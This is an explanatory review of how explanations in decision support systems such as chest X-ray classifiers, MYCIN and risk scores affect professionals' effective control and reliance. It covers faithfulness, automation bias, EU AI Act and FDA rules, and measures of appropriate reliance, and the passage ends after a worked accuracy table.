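# How explanations affect professionals' control and reliance when they use decision support systems

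## What do decision support systems explain, and what counts as professional control?

A decision support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and case workers to pick out files for a closer look. Medical versions date back to the late 1950s (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*), and the first ones ran on explicit rules. Many current systems instead use machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's numerical settings over many past cases until its outputs match the recorded answers. A large model has millions of these settings, and nobody can tell from them why it produced a particular output.

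Many decision support systems show explanations, meaning anything that accompanies a recommendation to convey how or why the system reached it. Designers and regulators often assume that a professional who sees an explanation stays in control of the decision. How far this is true depends on the kind of explanation and on what "control" means.

### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a junior doctor in an emergency department sees a patient who is short of breath. The patient is too ill to stand, so a radiographer takes a chest X-ray at the bedside. A classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, scores the image for each finding it covers and flags any finding that scores above the threshold its developers set for it. In this case, it flags cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The doctor's screen shows the X-ray, the word "cardiomegaly", a confidence score of 0.82 and a coloured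 patch over the heart. The doctor may look at the image again, considers the patient's history, and then accepts, edits or rejects the proposed finding. The diagnosis goes into the record under the doctor's name.

A model's confidence score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean that 82 of 100 such flags are right. Flags can often be wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two research classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the site. A doctor has to judge such flags one by one, and the explanation is supposed to help.

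### Four kinds of explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) treats feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and explanations by example as the most common kinds of explanation in decision support. Language models have added a fourth kind, the written rationale, which gives an explanation in ordinary sentences. For the patient with the flagged heart, the four might look like this.

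| Kind | What the doctor would see | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A heat map over the X-ray, brightest along the edge of the heart | What it was about that region that raised the score |
| Similar past case | An earlier patient's X-ray with a confirmed enlarged heart | Whether the two images resemble each other in the heart or in something irrelevant, such as the scanner |
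| Counterfactual explanation | "With a heart less than half as wide as the chest, the result would be: no finding" | Whether other changes would have tipped the result as well |
| Written rationale | "The heart is more than half as wide as the chest, which suggests cardiomegaly" | Whether the sentence describes what the model computed |

A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to the recommendation. For a risk score based on a patient's file, it might list age, blood pressure and laboratory values, each with a weight. For an image, the inputs are pixels and the attribution is a heat map, often called a "saliency map" in the literature.

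A counterfactual explanation says what would have to differ in the case for the recommendation to change. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) gives the general form as "if A had been A\*, the outcome would have been X and not Y". Researchers have built such explanations for X-rays in both words and pictures. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024), a larger heart diameter and a larger ratio of heart width to chest width were among the changes that did most to turn a "no finding" image into one of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The method in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) redraws the X-ray with a clinical feature exaggerated or reduced. It worked well for enlarged hearts, as in the example of the doctor, and poorly for smaller abnormalities such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

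### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from the American courts, where judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. A model of three if-then rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. A judge can check the rules against the file in a minute, and can see and allow for what they leave out, such as how serious the current charge is. COMPAS also leaves that out, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

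For an opaque model, by contrast, developers add an explanation afterwards, usually with separate software that probes or approximates the model. This is the norm in medicine. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 evaluations of clinical systems that give explanations, and over 80% used explanations added in this way.

An added explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't correctly describe what produced the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

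Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can never be fully faithful to it. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be identical to the model, and the opaque version would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs almost perfectly may use different inputs. For example, race correlates with age and criminal history in American arrest data, so a rule based on race could closely match the outputs of a risk model that never uses race. A judge who took that rule as the model's reason would be misled.

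The argument is strong against approximations presented as the model's own reasons, but weaker against partial descriptions, which can be correct in what they include. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation always loses information and conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and type of case. They also warn against taking the label "interpretable" on trust. Some researchers regarded attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this. Rudin's best examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

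Heat maps are the most tested type of explanation. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Each map shows which part of the image the model used, but not how the model used it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reported the more basic failure that some popular methods produced maps that did not depend on the model at all. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that part of this result may be an artefact of the tasks used in the experiments.

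A common test today is to cover the brightest patches of the map one after another and record how far the model's confidence falls, as *Soft-CAM* (2025) does for medical images. A steep fall suggests that the patches mattered. However, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points to evidence that filling the patches with one fixed value can distort the result. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combined a covering test with two comparisons against regions that radiologists had marked. Every medical vision-language model in the audit, which takes in an image and answers in text, failed at least one of the three tests, while the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, only the covering test provides evidence about faithfulness, because agreement with a radiologist's markings measures plausibility.

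Written rationales are harder to check. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce output that resembles a good human explanation whether or not the model reasoned that way, so Jacovi and Goldberg see no guarantee that the output is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about current language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive but still miss the computations that led to the output.

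A heat map can faithfully reflect a model without helping a doctor see that the model is wrong. The maps in the study by Chapagai and colleagues changed completely when the researchers scrambled the models' final layers, so they did reflect what the models had learned. On a set of 520 findings, the brightest point of the better model's map fell inside the abnormal area 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for radiologists. The researchers then tested whether flags were more likely to be correct when the map concentrated on the chest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of correct flags from incorrect ones, the two models' maps scored 0.484 and 0.524 at the training hospital, while the models' own margin over the threshold scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the map to the confidence measures never improved the score by more than about 0.01.

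They also give a mathematical reason that applies to one common type of network. Its heat map is exactly its score spread out over the picture, so the map is about as faithful as a map can be but gives the doctor no independent check on the score. Software, not doctors, judged these maps, and a person might notice something that a measure of concentration misses.

### Authority, effective control and the feeling of deciding

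Formal authority is the right to override the system, that is, to depart from its recommendation. The European Union's AI Act sets out this right for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Beyond this authority, the article requires them to interpret the output correctly and to be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These requirements do not apply yet. They will apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI inside products that EU law already regulates, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

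Effective control means being able to tell when the system is wrong and to change the outcome accordingly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Effective control depends mainly on the first two. An overseer can lack causal power even where the rules grant authority. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. The overseer's knowledge need only be good enough to recognise the risk and know what to do about it. Explanations, they add, are arguably one way to provide that knowledge.

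Perceived autonomy is how much a person feels that a decision was their own. It is narrower than what philosophers mean by autonomy, which also involves competence and values that are truly one's own.

The junior doctor can have the authority to decide and the feeling of control without having effective control. At the bedside, the X-ray beam usually enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger than it is. Suppose that the patient's heart is normal, but the classifier does not correct for the angle and the doctor has not yet learned to. The classifier flags cardiomegaly, and the heat map highlights the heart, as it would in a real case. The doctor studies the image, finds the proposal convincing and signs. The doctor could have removed the diagnosis with one click and would truthfully describe the decision as their own, but nothing on the screen distinguished this flag from a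 correct one.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) say in *Autonomy by Design* that AI decision support generally lacks such warning signs. Radiologists learn to recognise how an MRI scan can go wrong, for example when the patient fails to hold their breath, and they pause the scan. Most AI systems give no comparable signals, so users have to rely on general claims about accuracy and cannot tell when to stop accepting the system's output and start questioning it.

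Professionals can also have other parts of control without having all of them. A nurse may see that an alert is wrong but lack the right to dismiss it. A planner may have both the knowledge and the right to reject the system's advice but still feel pressured to follow it.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice in one's own decision. *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review, says that trust guides reliance, especially when a machine is too complex to understand completely. But trust and reliance can differ. A doctor with a full waiting room may follow a system she distrusts, and another who thinks highly of the same system may reject its advice on one patient. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds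 that a recorded decision that agrees with the system's advice doesn't prove reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer alone.

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will do well on average but overrely every time the system errs.

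Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not report it. Automation bias describes how a person works, while overreliance is a result, and either can occur without the other. A doctor who accepts a recommendation without checking it may happen to be right, and a doctor who checks carefully may still reach the same wrong conclusion as the system.

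Wrong advice made radiologists much less accurate in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists were always free to choose a different rating. Because the system was simulated and had a high error rate, these figures do not show how often such mistakes occur in a clinic.

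Omission errors are particularly difficult for explanations to address because explanations normally accompany something the system has reported. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their classifiers to the second American hospital without changing its thresholds, it flagged fewer than one in a hundred cases of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). A doctor using a screen that explains only flags would have seen no heat map for the other cases.

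## Why were explanations expected to keep professionals in control?

The expectation that explanations would keep professionals in control goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reached conclusions by applying rules from specialists. Such a program could print the rules it had used, and a doctor could read and dispute them. Researchers, and later lawmakers, expected the same of explanations from machine-learning systems, which usually have no such rules to print.

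### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

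MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish its identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was unknown, determining it became a new goal, and the program prompted the doctor for facts that no rule could supply. It recorded every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

MYCIN's explanations came from this record. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program listed what it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then showed the rule it was trying to apply, which was that if the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. When the doctor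 typed WHY again, the program showed its broader goal, which was to use the family to identify the exact organism.

HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it cited a rule and the strength of its conclusion. If the doctor asked how it had established the stain result, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered, so a doctor who had typed the wrong result could find the mistake.

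These explanations were faithful because they were English translations of the rules the program had run. The doctor could also check most of the rules' conditions against the laboratory report. But the explanations gave no reason to believe the rules themselves. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, uses the term "support knowledge" for what was missing, the mechanisms that connect a rule's conditions to its conclusion. Specialists could often supply this knowledge from memory, but students could not.

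According to the same history, the feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, and the group realised that an English version would be useful to doctors. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, gave the idea a clearer purpose when it argued that a program should identify its facts and deductions so that an expert "can correct one or more of them if necessary".

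By the 1980s the MYCIN group had five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The group also argued that because doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, they must understand why it is appropriate and sometimes be persuaded that it is. But persuasion helps keep doctors in control only when the advice is right, because a persuasive explanation of wrong advice discourages the correction that Gorry wanted to make possible.

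### What the early studies measured

Doctors wanted explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reported a survey of 146 doctors, of whom 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 were other doctors at Stanford or affiliated with it. The doctors rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came second to last, at −0.45.

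The doctors may still have cared about accuracy despite the low score, because the statement they rated set a standard of perfection. A doctor who expects some errors has good reason to want to see the system's reasoning. But the survey recorded what doctors said would make a system acceptable, not whether explanations would help them catch a wrong diagnosis, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. Teach and Shortliffe recommended explanations that were "understandable and persuasive", and warned that doctors would probably reject a system that gave dogmatic advice.

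*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) observed that researchers had assumed ever since MYCIN that explanations were necessary, without a theory of why people would use them.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, also found little evidence on whether explanations changed what people believed. They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps that led to a conclusion, a justification gives the grounds for a step, and a strategy explanation describes the overall plan. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

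Justifications supply the support knowledge that MYCIN lacked, so they let users learn more. But the result is ambiguous as evidence about control, because greater acceptance is good only if the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields like auditing, where it is hard to check whether a decision is correct. Users in those fields have little else to weigh against a convincing argument.

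In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed many studies, most of them on rule-based and similar systems. They concluded that well-designed explanations improved performance, learning and users' opinions of the system. They said explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when users want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Because people will not use an explanation that takes too much effort to get, Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not be intrusive.

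This makes it harder for explanations to keep professionals in control. If people consult an explanation because they have noticed an anomaly, it may help them investigate a suspicion they already have. It is less likely to help them catch an error that looks normal, such as the false finding of an enlarged heart in the previous section's example. Displaying the explanation automatically does not make the doctor suspect an error.

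### The chain from explanation to override

Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, describes the common assumption behind using explanations as a safeguard: if a system shows "flu, 80%" and also shows that sneezing and a headache contributed to the prediction, the doctor can make a more informed decision. For that information to prevent a mistake, six things have to happen in sequence.

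| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | It correctly describes what produced this particular recommendation |
| The professional reads it | There is time to read it and a reason to do so |
| The professional understands it | It uses terms that the professional knows and can interpret correctly |
| The professional compares it with the case | The professional has evidence that doesn't come from the system |
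| The professional spots the error | Something in the explanation, set against the case, reveals that the recommendation is wrong |
| The professional overrides | The professional has the authority to depart from the advice and is willing to use it |

As an illustration, if each of the six steps has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain has only about a 53% chance (0.9⁶). Showing that one step succeeds, for example that users understand an explanation, therefore provides little evidence about the outcome.

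Professionals can also catch errors without this chain. Many would notice some wrong recommendations without an explanation, so the benefit of explanations is only the additional errors they help people catch. Even an explanation that misdescribes the model can occasionally help. If a heat map for an enlarged heart is brightest over the patient's shoulder, a doctor may become suspicious and look again.

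MYCIN met several of these assumptions unusually well. Its explanations accurately reflected its reasoning, and a doctor who typed WHY had already decided to read the answer. If the program had a wrong stain result, the explanation showed it, and the doctor could check it against the laboratory report. A mistaken rule was harder to catch because the doctor had to know enough microbiology to dispute it.

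A heat map gives the doctor much less to check, because it doesn't state a premise that the doctor could measure, such as "the heart is more than half as wide as the chest". Even a perfectly faithful map can therefore leave the error hidden, as in the bedside example. The most demanding assumption in the chain is that the explanation will reveal the error, and research that only improves faithfulness does not address it. Later sections discuss experiments with professionals that test whether the remaining steps hold in practice.

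### How European law adopted the chain

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this reasoning into legal duties. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, *Recital 72* of the Act's preamble presents transparency as a response to concerns about the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

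Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", in the words of the European Commission's official page. Providers must do this as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

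Neither article clearly requires an explanation for every recommendation. A heat map or a written rationale could help an overseer interpret the output, but good documentation, training and an interpretable model might also do so. The articles also do not guarantee that an overseer who can interpret the output will compare it with the case. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example from camera images. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

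Oversight is also only one of several safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act has separate requirements for risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. A provider that supplies explanations must therefore still show that the system works.

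The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, who must enable awareness of automation bias. It argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital gives a doctor two minutes per scan, for example, the time pressure can undo any effect of the provider's warning. The Act focuses more on what overseers must be able to understand than on the conditions in which they work.

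An amending law postponed these duties to the 2027 and 2028 dates given earlier. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

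In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU instead introduces them through the rules for each sector. Under the proposal, the duties owed to a doctor who uses an X-ray classifier would depend largely on medical device law.

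### The American exemption for software that a clinician can review

In United States law, by contrast, explanations help determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, and its developer then does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

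A program that recommends a drug from the patient's record could qualify, but the X-ray classifier from the previous section could not, however well it explained its output, because it analyses an image. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA recommended that programs describe their inputs, underlying logic, supporting data and validation results in plain language. It also said that software for urgent decisions would not qualify, because the clinician would not have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has seriously considered the reading step of the chain.

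The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave only a single recommendation generally fell outside the exemption. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The statute still requires independent review.

The American exemption depends more on professionals' ability to use explanations than the AI Act does. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy and testing, while under the exemption a clinician's ability to review the basis for the software's advice replaces the regulator's own review. If clinicians do not read that basis, or cannot tell a sound one from a flawed one, the exemption removes the regulator's review without an effective replacement.

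### Can validation replace explanation?

Some critics would accept evidence that a system works in place of an explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence of benefit justified both treatments. London argues that medicine should judge AI in the same way, by testing whether it is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and that insisting on explanations could deny patients a more accurate system.

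Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Like Rudin, they point out that a heat map does not show what the model responded to in the highlighted region. The doctor has to interpret it, and tends to assume that the model used the feature a doctor would have used. They recommend thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places, as a more direct safeguard. They still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing models, where experts can look for patterns over many cases.

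Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, develop this view in their 2026 position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify its performance. They criticize explanations added to opaque models to win users' trust, but they exempt interpretable models and accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations and few allowed the kind of interaction that helps people most. MYCIN had offered a simple version of such interaction in the 1970s.

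The comparison with aspirin is limited because a doctor who prescribes aspirin chooses the drug, watches the patient and can stop, whereas a decision support system affects the choice itself. If validation shows that the system is right 90% of the time, the doctor can judge how much to trust it in general, but still does not know whether a given recommendation is among the 10% that are wrong. Effective control requires the doctor to recognise those particular errors.

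This objection supports using explanations only if they distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, and the heat maps of Chapagai and colleagues barely did so. Validation can also provide more specific information than a single percentage. If tests show that a classifier often wrongly flags enlarged hearts on bedside X-rays, a doctor who knows this has reason to doubt such a flag for a particular patient. Local tests could also reveal omission errors, such as the missed cases of fluid in the lungs, which explanations attached only to flags cannot show.

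But testers can only break down results by categories they have thought of and for which they have enough cases. A patient with a rare combination of conditions may fit none of them. Validation also doesn't catch wrong entries in a patient's record, and a model that performs as well as it did in testing can still give bad advice from bad data. An explanation that lists the inputs, as MYCIN's did, may expose such a mistake. There is still a stronger case for putting validation first as a way to catch errors, and evidence is needed that explanations add something to it.

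### Accountability, contestation and patients

Defenders of explanations reply that catching errors is only one purpose of explanations. The oldest reply comes from the MYCIN group, which argued from the doctor's responsibility that people who are accountable for a decision should be able to give reasons for it. London's argument weakens this reply but does not refute it. Doctors already act on laboratory tests whose workings they could not describe in detail, and they can defend doing so by pointing to the test's record. A case worker who refuses someone a benefit would find it harder to defend the decision this way, because "the system is usually right" does not give that person a reason specific to their case.

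The argument from contestation is that people affected by a decision need an explanation to challenge it. Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they cannot see why an organisation made them. Austria's social ministry says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

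An applicant whom a bank has refused because of somebody else's debt needs to know that the debt counted, and validating the model's average accuracy does not reveal this. The explanation still has to be faithful to the model, or the applicant may dispute a factor that made no difference. This argument for explanations applies more widely than Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which covers only uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring. The article does not cover a diagnosis from an X-ray classifier that the law treats only as a medical product.

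For patients, the strongest argument for professional control concerns choices with no single correct answer. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that doctors have professional freedom because it serves the patient's health, well-being and wishes. Doctors have no right to ignore AI support merely to protect their own discretion when it demonstrably leads to better decisions for the patient. They may still depart from a recommendation when they have reason to think it is not best for this patient. The essay argues that to do so they need enough information about the system and its output, the competence to use that information, and a workplace that lets them deviate.

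This position is consistent with much of what London says about accuracy, but accuracy tests do not settle whether a system's goal matches the patient's. Suppose a system recommends an operation because it offers the best chance of survival, while the patient cares more about staying independent. A doctor who knows what the system was designed to optimise can discuss that difference with the patient. The doctor therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation's goal and the options it leaves out, which a heat map or a list of weighted inputs would not supply.

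## How is reliance measured, and what do explanations change on average?

To test whether explanations add anything, researchers randomly assign people to see a recommendation with or without an explanation, then compare the two groups' decisions. The result depends heavily on what researchers measure, because a group can make more correct decisions overall and still catch fewer of the system's errors.

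### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In most experiments on appropriate reliance, a participant judges a case alone, sees the system's advice, and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used this procedure. The first judgment shows what the participant would have decided without help, so researchers can see whether the advice changed the decision and whether it improved it.

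On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a heart is enlarged, the first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The advice confirmed a right judgment |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person abandoned a right judgment despite the advice |
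| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong advice misled the person |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice corrected the person |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person corrected a mistake that the system also made |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The advice confirmed a wrong judgment |

The simplest measures of overreliance and underreliance are how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Because these rates leave out what people judged before seeing the advice, they can't show whether the system misled a doctor or the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

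Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that make this distinction:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps their own judgment.

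Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays. On 20 of them the doctor is wrong at first and the system is right, and the doctor switches to the system's answer on 12, so relative AI reliance is 60%. On another 10 the doctor is right at first and the system is wrong, and the doctor keeps the original answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 70%. The ideal is 100% on both. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who ignored the system would score the reverse. Either number alone could therefore make poor judgment look perfect.

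Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 online crowd workers, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. All participants saw the system's prediction, and half also saw a feature attribution, which highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction most. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly, at 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them. The highlighted words may therefore have helped these lay participants accept corrections, but there was no sign that they helped anyone resist wrong advice.

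Schemmer and colleagues' two measures leave out every case in which the person and the system agree at first, because agreement does not prove reliance. But some of the most worrying errors occur in these cases. The junior doctor in the bedside example would probably have called the heart enlarged without any help. Relative self-reliance would not count that mistake, although an explanation that supported professional control should help to expose it.

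Asking for a first judgment also makes the experiment less realistic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real settings people see the case and the advice at the same time. People can also anchor on their first answer and become less willing to change it. Researchers can avoid both problems by showing the advice immediately, but then they don't learn what each person would have decided alone.

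### Why agreement is a poor measure

Some studies report only how often people's final decisions match the system's advice. This agreement rate can be high even when nobody relies on the system. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time even if the doctor never sees the advice.

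The agreement rate also does not show which recommendations people followed. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person who follows seven of the ten, which is an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, every final decision is right. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four final decisions are right.

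Many researchers also report the switch rate, which is how often people change their first judgment after seeing the advice. It comes closer to measuring influence, but it doesn't distinguish changes that correct a mistake from those that introduce one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish one situation from another. It compares people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. Part of the shortfall comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, and the rest from failing to tell the cases apart. A hospital might reduce the first part by telling doctors how accurate the system is. Explanations are supposed to reduce the second by giving doctors information about the particular case.

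### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is the most common measure. It matters to patients and applicants, but it combines two kinds of success: following correct advice and overriding wrong advice.

Let p be the system's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let a_R be the share of right recommendations that people follow, and a_W the share of wrong ones that they follow.

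When the advice is right, following it produces a right decision and overriding it produces a wrong one (assuming that each case has a single right answer). These cases contribute p·a_R to the total. When the advice is wrong, only an override can produce a right decision. People override a share 1 − a_W of the wrong recommendations, and each override has some chance q of landing on the right answer. These cases contribute (1 − p)(1 − a_W)·q. Together:

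final accuracy = p·a_R + (1 − p)(1 − a_W)·q

Schoeffer and colleagues analyse yes-or-no questions, where q is 1 because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With several possible diagnoses, q is lower because a doctor may replace the system's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

Suppose that a system is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that adding an explanation raises the share of right recommendations people follow from 85% to 90%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 55%. Over 100 cases, the results look like this.

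| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 81 |
| Error detection | 60% | 45% |

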